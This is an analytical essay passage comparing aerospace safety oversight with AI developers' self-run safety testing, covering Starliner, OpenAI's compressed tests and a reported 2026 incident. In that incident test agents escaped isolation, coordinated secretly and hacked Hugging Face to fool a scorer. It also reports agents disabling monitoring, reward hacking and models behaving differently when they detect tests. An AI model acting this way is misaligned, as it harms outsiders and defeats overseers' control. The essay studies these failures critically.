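NASA depended on Boeing in a similar way in its space business, under a different kind of contract. In 2014 NASA agreed to pay Boeing up to $4.2 billion to develop a capsule, later named Starliner, and fly crews to the International Space Station. SpaceX received a smaller contract for the same task. Both contracts were fixed-price, meaning that NASA pays agreed sums as the company reaches milestones and the company bears any overrun. NASA paid for extra tests under the older cost-plus contracts, but under a fixed price, each additional test the company chooses to run reduces its profit.

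Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew. Its clock was off by 11 hours because it had taken the time from the rocket at the wrong moment. The capsule fired its thrusters as if it were at a later stage of the mission, used too much fuel and could not reach the space station. While it was in orbit, engineers found a second software error that might have made the two sections of the spacecraft collide after they separated for re-entry. They corrected it hours before landing.

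Boeing had never run the software through the whole mission, from launch to docking. John Mulholland, who managed the programme, said in February 2020 that one such run would have taken more than 25 hours and that his team had thought it more logical to test the mission in shorter pieces. He denied that cost had been a key factor. Testing the pieces separately could miss an error in the handover between them. Boeing set aside $410 million for a second uncrewed flight, which it made in 2022.

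Boeing's fixed-price contract makes Mulholland's denial more believable than it might seem. The contract gave Boeing a reason to save 25 hours of testing, but it also made Boeing cover the cost of a failed flight. If Boeing had thought the clock error at all likely, it probably would have run the test. As with Mars Polar Lander, which never got a repeat test, the engineers seem to have overestimated what their earlier tests covered. NASA could have insisted on a complete run, but its commercial crew manager, Steve Stich, conceded in July 2020 that the agency might not have had enough people following Boeing's software. He said NASA had watched SpaceX more closely, whose methods were less familiar.

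Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its thrusters stopped working as it approached the International Space Station. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. Ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the astronauts home, but NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave. In August the agency decided to return Starliner without its crew.

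In that decision, NASA required Boeing to show that the capsule was safe, and Boeing could not do so to NASA's satisfaction. NASA had not required such proof before Challenger's last launch or during Columbia's last flight. NASA's technical authority gave engineers a formal way to object, but the agency also had an alternative, because SpaceX could bring the astronauts back. Columbia's managers had no spare spacecraft in orbit in 2003. Starliner landed safely in September after 93 days, on a mission planned for eight to 14, and the astronauts came home with SpaceX the following March.

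The decision to launch looks worse than the decision about the return. In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to examine the technical, organisational and cultural causes of the flight's problems, and the team finished its report that November. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026), the findings included hardware failures, cultural problems and gaps in qualification, the process of proving that a design works in the conditions it will meet. Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026) reported that the team also described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct.

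NASA took some of the blame for the Starliner mishap, acknowledging that it had accepted the spacecraft Boeing built and launched two astronauts in it. The investigation faulted the agency's own leadership and culture, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). NASA wanted two companies that could carry crews, so that a fault at one would not leave it without transport for astronauts. This was a good safety policy, but it also gave the people who accepted Starliner a reason to want it to succeed.

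Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical faults and changed its culture, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. On 19 February 2026, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman published his letter to staff about the investigation. The letter said that the safety panel Congress had created after the Apollo fire would brief lawmakers within a week, NASASpaceflight (2026) reported.

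Isaacman also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, which NASA had used for Challenger and Columbia. The category is based on the cost of the damage as well as deaths, and it requires the most thorough kind of investigation. NASA did not apply it until 17 months after the landing.

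## AI developers' own safety testing, 2021 to 2026

Boeing's delegated employees worked under a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft, but American AI companies need no such approval before they train or release a model. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, choose their own safety tests, run most of them themselves and decide whether the results justify a delay. By the IEEE standard's definitions, this is internal verification at best, because the company that wants to launch the model also manages and funds the testers.

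### What developers test and when

Some tests measure capability, meaning what a model could do if somebody misused it or nobody supervised it. Testers check, for example, whether it can break into a computer network or help an amateur make a biological weapon. They often switch off the model's safeguards first, because a refusal shows little about what the model could do for someone who got around it. Other tests examine alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers and users intend even when cheating would be easier. Developers also test the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that track the model's actions.

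*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger from an AI model begins before release. A model could escape control, or a thief could steal it, while it is still in development. Companies may also use their most advanced models internally for long periods to speed up research, and outside regulators cannot see this use. A developer therefore has to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further and to use in-house, as well as whether it is safe enough to sell. Tests in the week before launch come too late to inform the first two decisions.

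Some people in the industry doubt that a laboratory is the right place to look for faults. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Public release does help, because millions of users will find faults that a small team misses, and a developer can often correct a chatbot quickly. But it works as a test only for harms that the public can tolerate while the developer learns about them.

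### A model of the race

Kierans and colleagues also say that competition pushes AI companies to improve capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how much safety developers might sacrifice under such competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), before OpenAI existed.

In one model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

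Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in ability, and cutting precautions is the easiest way to get ahead.

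Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to a rival, is worth *se* to that team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Against this, it faces an extra ε chance of disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

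*s* = μ / (*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness. The advantage it gets from a cut stays the same.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the biggest risks. A team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If all the teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so it takes less care when a rival is close behind.

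With μ set at 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% | 18.8% | 44.4% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% | 22.9% | 45.2% |

More information raises the risk in every column. Teams have no special reason to gamble if they don't know they are weak, or to hurry if they are leading and can't see a rival close behind. However, when skill and enmity both matter little, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. More competitors can also reduce the risk, contrary to the general pattern, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With μ at 5 and *e*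 at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

The programme in the earlier worked example skipped a worthwhile test because it bore only a fifth of the loss. In the race model, the winner suffers from a disaster as much as anyone, but it still cuts precautions because it dislikes losing to a rival. A company may therefore race even if it takes the danger seriously.

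The model leaves out that real developers release several AI systems a year and have no single finishing line, so they can learn from a near miss. It also leaves out that careful testing can win customers. The companies do know a lot about each other, from published test scores and from products anyone can try, which puts them closest to the bottom row of the table. That is a poor argument for secrecy, because secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to agree on limits. Armstrong and colleagues make this point, and preferred to reduce enmity through joint projects and shared aims.

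### Days where testers once had months

Before OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024, some members of its safety team felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in order to meet a date set by the company's leaders, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal. The story relied on three anonymous sources. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

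The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* reported that a member of OpenAI's team responsible for catastrophic risks admitted that the GPT-4o tests had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* quoted a spokesman who said the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. Both statements could be true if the team ran every planned test in a great hurry. The Post reported that testing took one week, and Fortune (2024) reported nine days. Neither account identified a danger that the testers missed, so the episode is good evidence of schedule pressure but poor evidence of its effect on safety.

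Besides having little time, OpenAI's safety researchers reportedly lacked computing power. The company had promised a fifth of its computing power to work on controlling the most dangerous kind of AI but never delivered it, according to sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024). If the sources are right, the safety team lacked what IEEE calls financial independence, because other people in the company could withhold the computing power it needed for most of its work.

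In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the work, also described fewer resources and less thorough tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One of the most demanding tests gives a model extra training on dangerous material to see how far its abilities could go. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had reportedly run this test only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model, and then released a later version.

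OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation can justify fewer days of testing, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But it helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to ask about, which experienced testers need time to find. The claim about checkpoints would be more convincing if OpenAI had shown the comparison. Boeing had also relied on a safety assessment of an earlier version of MCAS. Repeating a sample of the tests on the final models would show whether they were nearly identical to the checkpoints, and would probably take much less time than the original tests.

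### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. Each sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists the safeguards the developer must have in place once a model crosses one. Like a mandated test, a framework sets requirements before a launch date is close. But a company can change its own framework whenever it likes, which it can't do with a test required by Congress or the FAA.

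Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its framework to allow the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's framework similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them.

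In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for this is that if the more careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer loses its influence over how others build AI. But such a rule requires caution when the developer has least to lose by it. It closely resembles the race model with full information, in which the leader's safety rises and falls with its lead. A rival's progress also does not make a model less dangerous. Falling behind a competitor is much like cost and delay, which NASA's slides on waivers rejected as reasons for permanent exceptions. If every developer reserves the right to relax its rules when another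 does, one careless release could lead them all to do so.

Outsiders have also accused OpenAI of breaking rules that were still in force. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had violated California's new AI safety law, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI law*, 2026). In July, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that two more of the company's models might have become dangerous enough that its own policy required it to pause their development. OpenAI had just disclosed that those models had attacked another company during a test.

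### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to find out how well its models could discover and exploit security flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of the models that can use software tools and work for long periods without human direction. Each was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access. But many of them found one another, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

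At OpenAI's request, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early reports said that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, and they wanted to fool it. OpenAI had not included such a check in its version of the test, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

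OpenAI's faulty test provoked some of the dangerous behaviour, whereas the faulty instrument at Perkin-Elmer only gave a wrong measurement. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and Wijk and colleagues found that some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that it had allowed some agents an enormous amount of reasoning.

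OpenAI had several chances to stop before the attack. Its two reports give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
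| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared internal service, and responders found that it had been compromised | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks after the 27 June alert and four days after the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

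Neither report gives any sign that a deadline led staff to let the test run on in June or to restart it in July. Vaughan's account of gradual acceptance seems to fit better. People who saw each warning treated it as a fault in the computer system that security staff could repair, and the July repairs were real. OpenAI says it had not yet understood what the messages and the internet access meant for the control of its models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI later concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

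### Which checks were missing

When customers use OpenAI's models, several protections apply, including filters, standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. None of these applied during the July tests. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, since it wanted to know the models' full abilities. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and software from its public products could make the agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task.

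OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning and alert staff to signs of cheating or sabotage. The monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. A monitor that only alerts people does not change the test score, so the need to measure full ability does not explain this gap.

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably an overestimate, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from investigating this attack. It also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, but on 27 June they traced an alert to the test that had caused it and let the test continue.

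The isolation had depended too heavily on a few shared systems. OpenAI says it is adding separate layers of control, so that a single failure no longer lets agents out, and will test them continually.

OpenAI's training methods had also contributed to the attack. The company reviewed a training run that had helped produce the main model involved and found that agents had increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and ways round the rules, and that rewards had reinforced this behaviour. It was easier to score whether an agent had finished a task than how it had done so, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

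Most of OpenAI's new rules are technical, but one changes the burden of proof. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They do not have to prove that an agent is dangerous before stopping it, whereas Thiokol's engineers in effect had to prove that the O-rings were dangerous, and Rocha's team had to do the same with the foam. According to its technical report, OpenAI is also working on software to stop tests automatically when nobody responds, and will define who may halt a run and who may approve a restart. Previously, responders could not be sure which of those decisions were theirs.

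The outside investigation cannot confirm most of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and accepted no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the incidents during training in May, so OpenAI is the only source for the explanation of why the earlier warnings had no effect.

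Similar failures at other developers make it harder to blame the problem on one company's culture. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

### California's complaint

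On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

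No court has ruled on these allegations. The 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

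The two sides agree on much of what happened. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* notes that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI also accepts that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. The two sides disagree about how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's reports say its own alert on 19 July started the inquiry. In either case, the agents had finished the break-in about a week earlier.

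Motive is harder to establish, because evidence that OpenAI missed warnings does not show that it ignored them to move faster. Bartlit's team had the same difficulty with the time-saving decisions at Macondo. Emails about why the tests resumed on 7 July would be much better evidence than the general accusation about culture, and a lawsuit is one way to obtain them.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count the violations differently. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face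 Hack* (2026). Those orders could affect the company's decisions far more than the penalties would.

According to the Associated Press, Bonta also said in the complaint that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, OpenAI's main remedy, wider monitoring, will help only as long as the agents cannot interfere with it.

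### Whether the pauses show that internal checks work

OpenAI slowed down after the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run and moved staff to security and alignment. The company said this work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

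These measures cost money and gave rivals time to catch up, and the race model would not predict them from companies so closely matched. But OpenAI's August pause came after its agents had harmed another company and Hugging Face had made the attack public. The eight weeks before that, from late May to 19 July, are stronger evidence about internal checks. Staff saw repeated warnings during that time but never stopped the tests for more than a couple of days.

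Stopping tests prevents accidents during testing, but the developer learns less about what the model can do. It makes the public safer only if the developer also delays further training and release.

Events in September are better evidence that internal checks can work. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a launch date because of a fault its own testers had found, whereas the GPT-4o testers in 2024 had worked to a fixed date.

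How strongly the cancelled launch shows that OpenAI's checks work depends on what the company would have done without the attack. By late August, Axios was reporting a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and requests from other states to preserve documents. At that point, releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its limits would have been very hard to defend. People can also become less careful after a long run without losses, as happened in SUBSAFE. A launch cancelled in a year without incidents or investigations would be better evidence of how strong a company's checks are.

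The public also knows only about the pauses that companies announce or journalists discover. Developers may have quietly delayed other models for good reasons and released some over their testers' objections. Without a count of both, nobody can say how often internal tests change a release decision.

The pauses also have not changed who decides whether to launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own safety leaders, judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. The leaders who receive advice to stop are also responsible for the launch date. NASA's administrator was in the same position in 2006, when he overruled his safety chief and chief engineer.

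## Whether aerospace oversight suits AI development

In March 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, complained that people who worried about AI catastrophe had rejected safety practices common in other engineering fields. He called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" ever made by a group of very smart people. He wanted AI developers to find and rank hazards, and to explain their analysis so that others could follow it. The next year he asked for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected many of Achiam's statements in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, replied that ordinary safety practices were necessary and better than what AI companies were doing, but would not be enough.

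*Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI policy website, also argues for borrowing from aerospace. It draws three lessons from Challenger: NASA put the schedule first, did not understand the O-ring problem and had a poor safety culture. Managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 and engineers at 1 in 100, and NASA eventually lost two in 135 missions. The essay recommends the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme to AI developers, but oversells it by blaming the loss of USS Scorpion on her lack of SUBSAFE certification. The programme would probably not have saved her. The essay concedes that nobody can reliably predict the risks of a system they do not understand, and that nobody yet understands general-purpose AI well enough.

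### How engineers assure an autopilot

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent their careers on critical systems and describe themselves as outsiders to AI, break the traditional process into eight steps:

| Step | For an autopilot |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, and the sensors and how often they fail |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the altitude within a set range |
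| 3. Look for hazards | The nose pitches down without a command |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Check that the requirements cover every hazard | Include hazards that the safeguards themselves add |
| 6. Specify how the system will work | Describe the design in detail |
| 7. Build it and verify it | Review the code, analyse it and run tests |
| 8. Make the overall case for safety | Give the argument and evidence for putting the aircraft into service |

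A company that builds a general-purpose AI model doesn't know where its customers will use it, which makes the first five steps difficult. The next two are difficult because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. Testers therefore have to give the model inputs and examine the outputs, and Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests "deliver very low confidence". They recommend working through some representative uses in full and surrounding the model with simpler components, called guards, that check its actions. A guard can be much simpler than the model because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

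Aviation has not worked out how to certify AI for its own aircraft. According to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025), traditional certification cannot handle software as opaque and unpredictable as modern AI, and standards bodies have focused on less critical uses, such as route planning.

AI developers have borrowed one aerospace idea, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that researchers have mostly taken the name without the method. In aerospace and nuclear power, engineers begin the case early in development and keep revising it until the system is retired. In AI, researchers tend to write it at the end, to justify a release by showing that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions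 its designers made over years, and testing before release is only one step. If AI developers leave out the earlier steps, they can't cite the record of other industries as evidence that safety cases work.

### What high-reliability engineering takes for granted

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Byrnes had worked as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they understood it well enough to predict its performance. Their tests produced masses of measurements as well as a pass or fail result, and any mismatch with the predictions meant the engineers had misunderstood something. By that standard, the curved stripes in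 Perkin-Elmer's images of the Hubble mirror were what a good test should produce, but the company's staff explained them away.

Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. Much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. A list of prohibitions would not work either, because a capable AI would find loopholes, and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the spirit of the rules.

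He still thinks AGI will need the depth of understanding that this kind of engineering provides, though perhaps of its motives more than its individual actions. Once AI systems are able to seize power and keep it, developers may get no second attempt, just as his colleagues could not bring their sensor back from the Sun for repairs. He admits that he does not know how to get that understanding.

Readers of Byrnes's post replied that developers already write long specifications for chatbots, with fairly good results. One suggested aiming for 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes answered that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Another reader proposed running many copies of an AI, as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If one copy in a thousand misbehaves and the copies err independently, the chance that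 at least two of three misbehave at once is about three in a million. But copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to share faults. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The two men disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Achiam's long specification is a reasonable tool for a chatbot that gives medical advice but a poor one for an AI that runs a company by itself.

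Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, is more concerned about time. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he writes that methods as mature as those of other industries could take decades to develop for AI. Nuclear regulators study a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators look for effects chosen in advance. AI might contribute to anything from cyberattacks to biological weapons, and some of these dangers have no past cases to study. Karnofsky wants companies to develop safety rules alongside their products, by publishing a rough version, finding its faults and improving it. He suggests that laws, which are harder to revise, require broad features such as outside audits and leave the details to companies.

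Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He makes a strong case that a rough rule now is better than a perfect rule in 2050. But a company can revise a rough rule because it has learned more about the danger or because the rule is about to delay a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their rules to take account of rivals, and those revisions did not make their tests more accurate. Companies could keep most of the speed Karnofsky wants if outsiders had to approve only the revisions that weaken a rule.

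### Where the comparison holds

Engineers can list most of the ways a pump or sensor might fail, although Boeing still missed a dangerous one in MCAS. Nuclear engineers also define the worst events a plant must survive, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such lists may be hard to make complete enough for AI, and Kierans and colleagues add that AI may gain abilities nobody foresaw. A developer can still list the outcomes it must prevent, such as an agent reaching the internet during a hacking test, without knowing every reason an AI might cause them.

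Designers can sometimes remove a danger altogether, which is better than estimating how rarely it will occur. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb (a fear Bloomfield and Rushby mention) because its core does not contain enough of the right material. The networks, permissions and alarms around an AI model are ordinary engineering, so aerospace methods suit them better than they suit the model itself. These barriers help only while the model stays inside them, and an AI entrepreneur of the kind Byrnes describes would have to deal with the outside world.

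The comparison is weaker for predicting behaviour in use from a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for doing so. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must resemble those in real use, and a good result must reflect a general property of the model rather than skill at the test. Even the first condition is hard to meet. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times daily.

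Aircraft makers face an even harder version of this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby put the required failure rate for extreme risks at one in a billion hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous operation. Manufacturers instead rely on backup systems and on their knowledge of how the parts work, which they check with tests. AI testers have little such knowledge to check. A clean result may mean that they missed something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams, groups who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources.

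An AI test can also measure the wrong thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a model can do something harmful does not show how often it will try. An agent may also get a high score by a method that would be unacceptable in real use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) therefore recommends reading the records of what an agent did as well as its score. This is closer to how Byrnes's colleagues tested their devices.

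Developers can learn something important even from imperfect tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to learn much about a model outside test settings, but he thought there was strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of goals beyond their task.

Unlike aircraft wings, AI models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning. Because the experimenters changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that awareness of a test affects the result.

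Suppose a model cheats on 5% of the tasks it thinks are real and 0.5% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will find cheating in 1.4% of tasks, less than a third of the rate in real use. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the underestimate. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models "in contexts where they believe they are not being watched or controlled".

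Inspectors of people and companies know this problem better than aircraft engineers do. The researchers in Gujarat dealt with it by having staff repeat pollution readings without warning. An AI developer could likewise compare test results with records of a model's ordinary work, although it would get most of those records only after it started using the model.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. When Boeing modified the 737, it could rely on earlier approvals for the parts that the changes did not affect. Further training can alter an AI model's behaviour in ways that nobody can trace to a particular part, so it is hard to say which old test results still apply. Boeing's safety analysts fell behind after one redesign of MCAS, and AI developers may release several models a year. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) notes that independent review of developers' own analysis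 coped well when aircraft makers adopted composite materials, but is proving hard to adapt to AI quickly enough. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to update their safety arguments frequently and automate some of the work, though some of the tools are still immature.

AI developers can borrow, almost unchanged, the practice of requiring safety approval before a dangerous test. Three Apollo astronauts died in a launch-pad test in 1967, and the Navy, which lost the submarine Thresher on a test dive, now certifies submarines before their sea trials as well as after them. An AI developer could similarly have someone outside the test team approve the isolation, the alarms and the procedures for stopping before a hazardous test begins. The case for this is in one respect stronger than the Navy's, because a sea trial mainly endangers the people aboard, while AI agents that escape from a test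 can harm outsiders who do not know about it.

### The incentive to cut checks

None of these differences reduces a manager's incentive to skip safety checks. The earlier worked example would have the same result if the system were an AI model instead of a spacecraft. An AI developer can therefore need the safeguards that aerospace uses to protect testing from deadline pressure, even if aerospace's tests are of little use to it.

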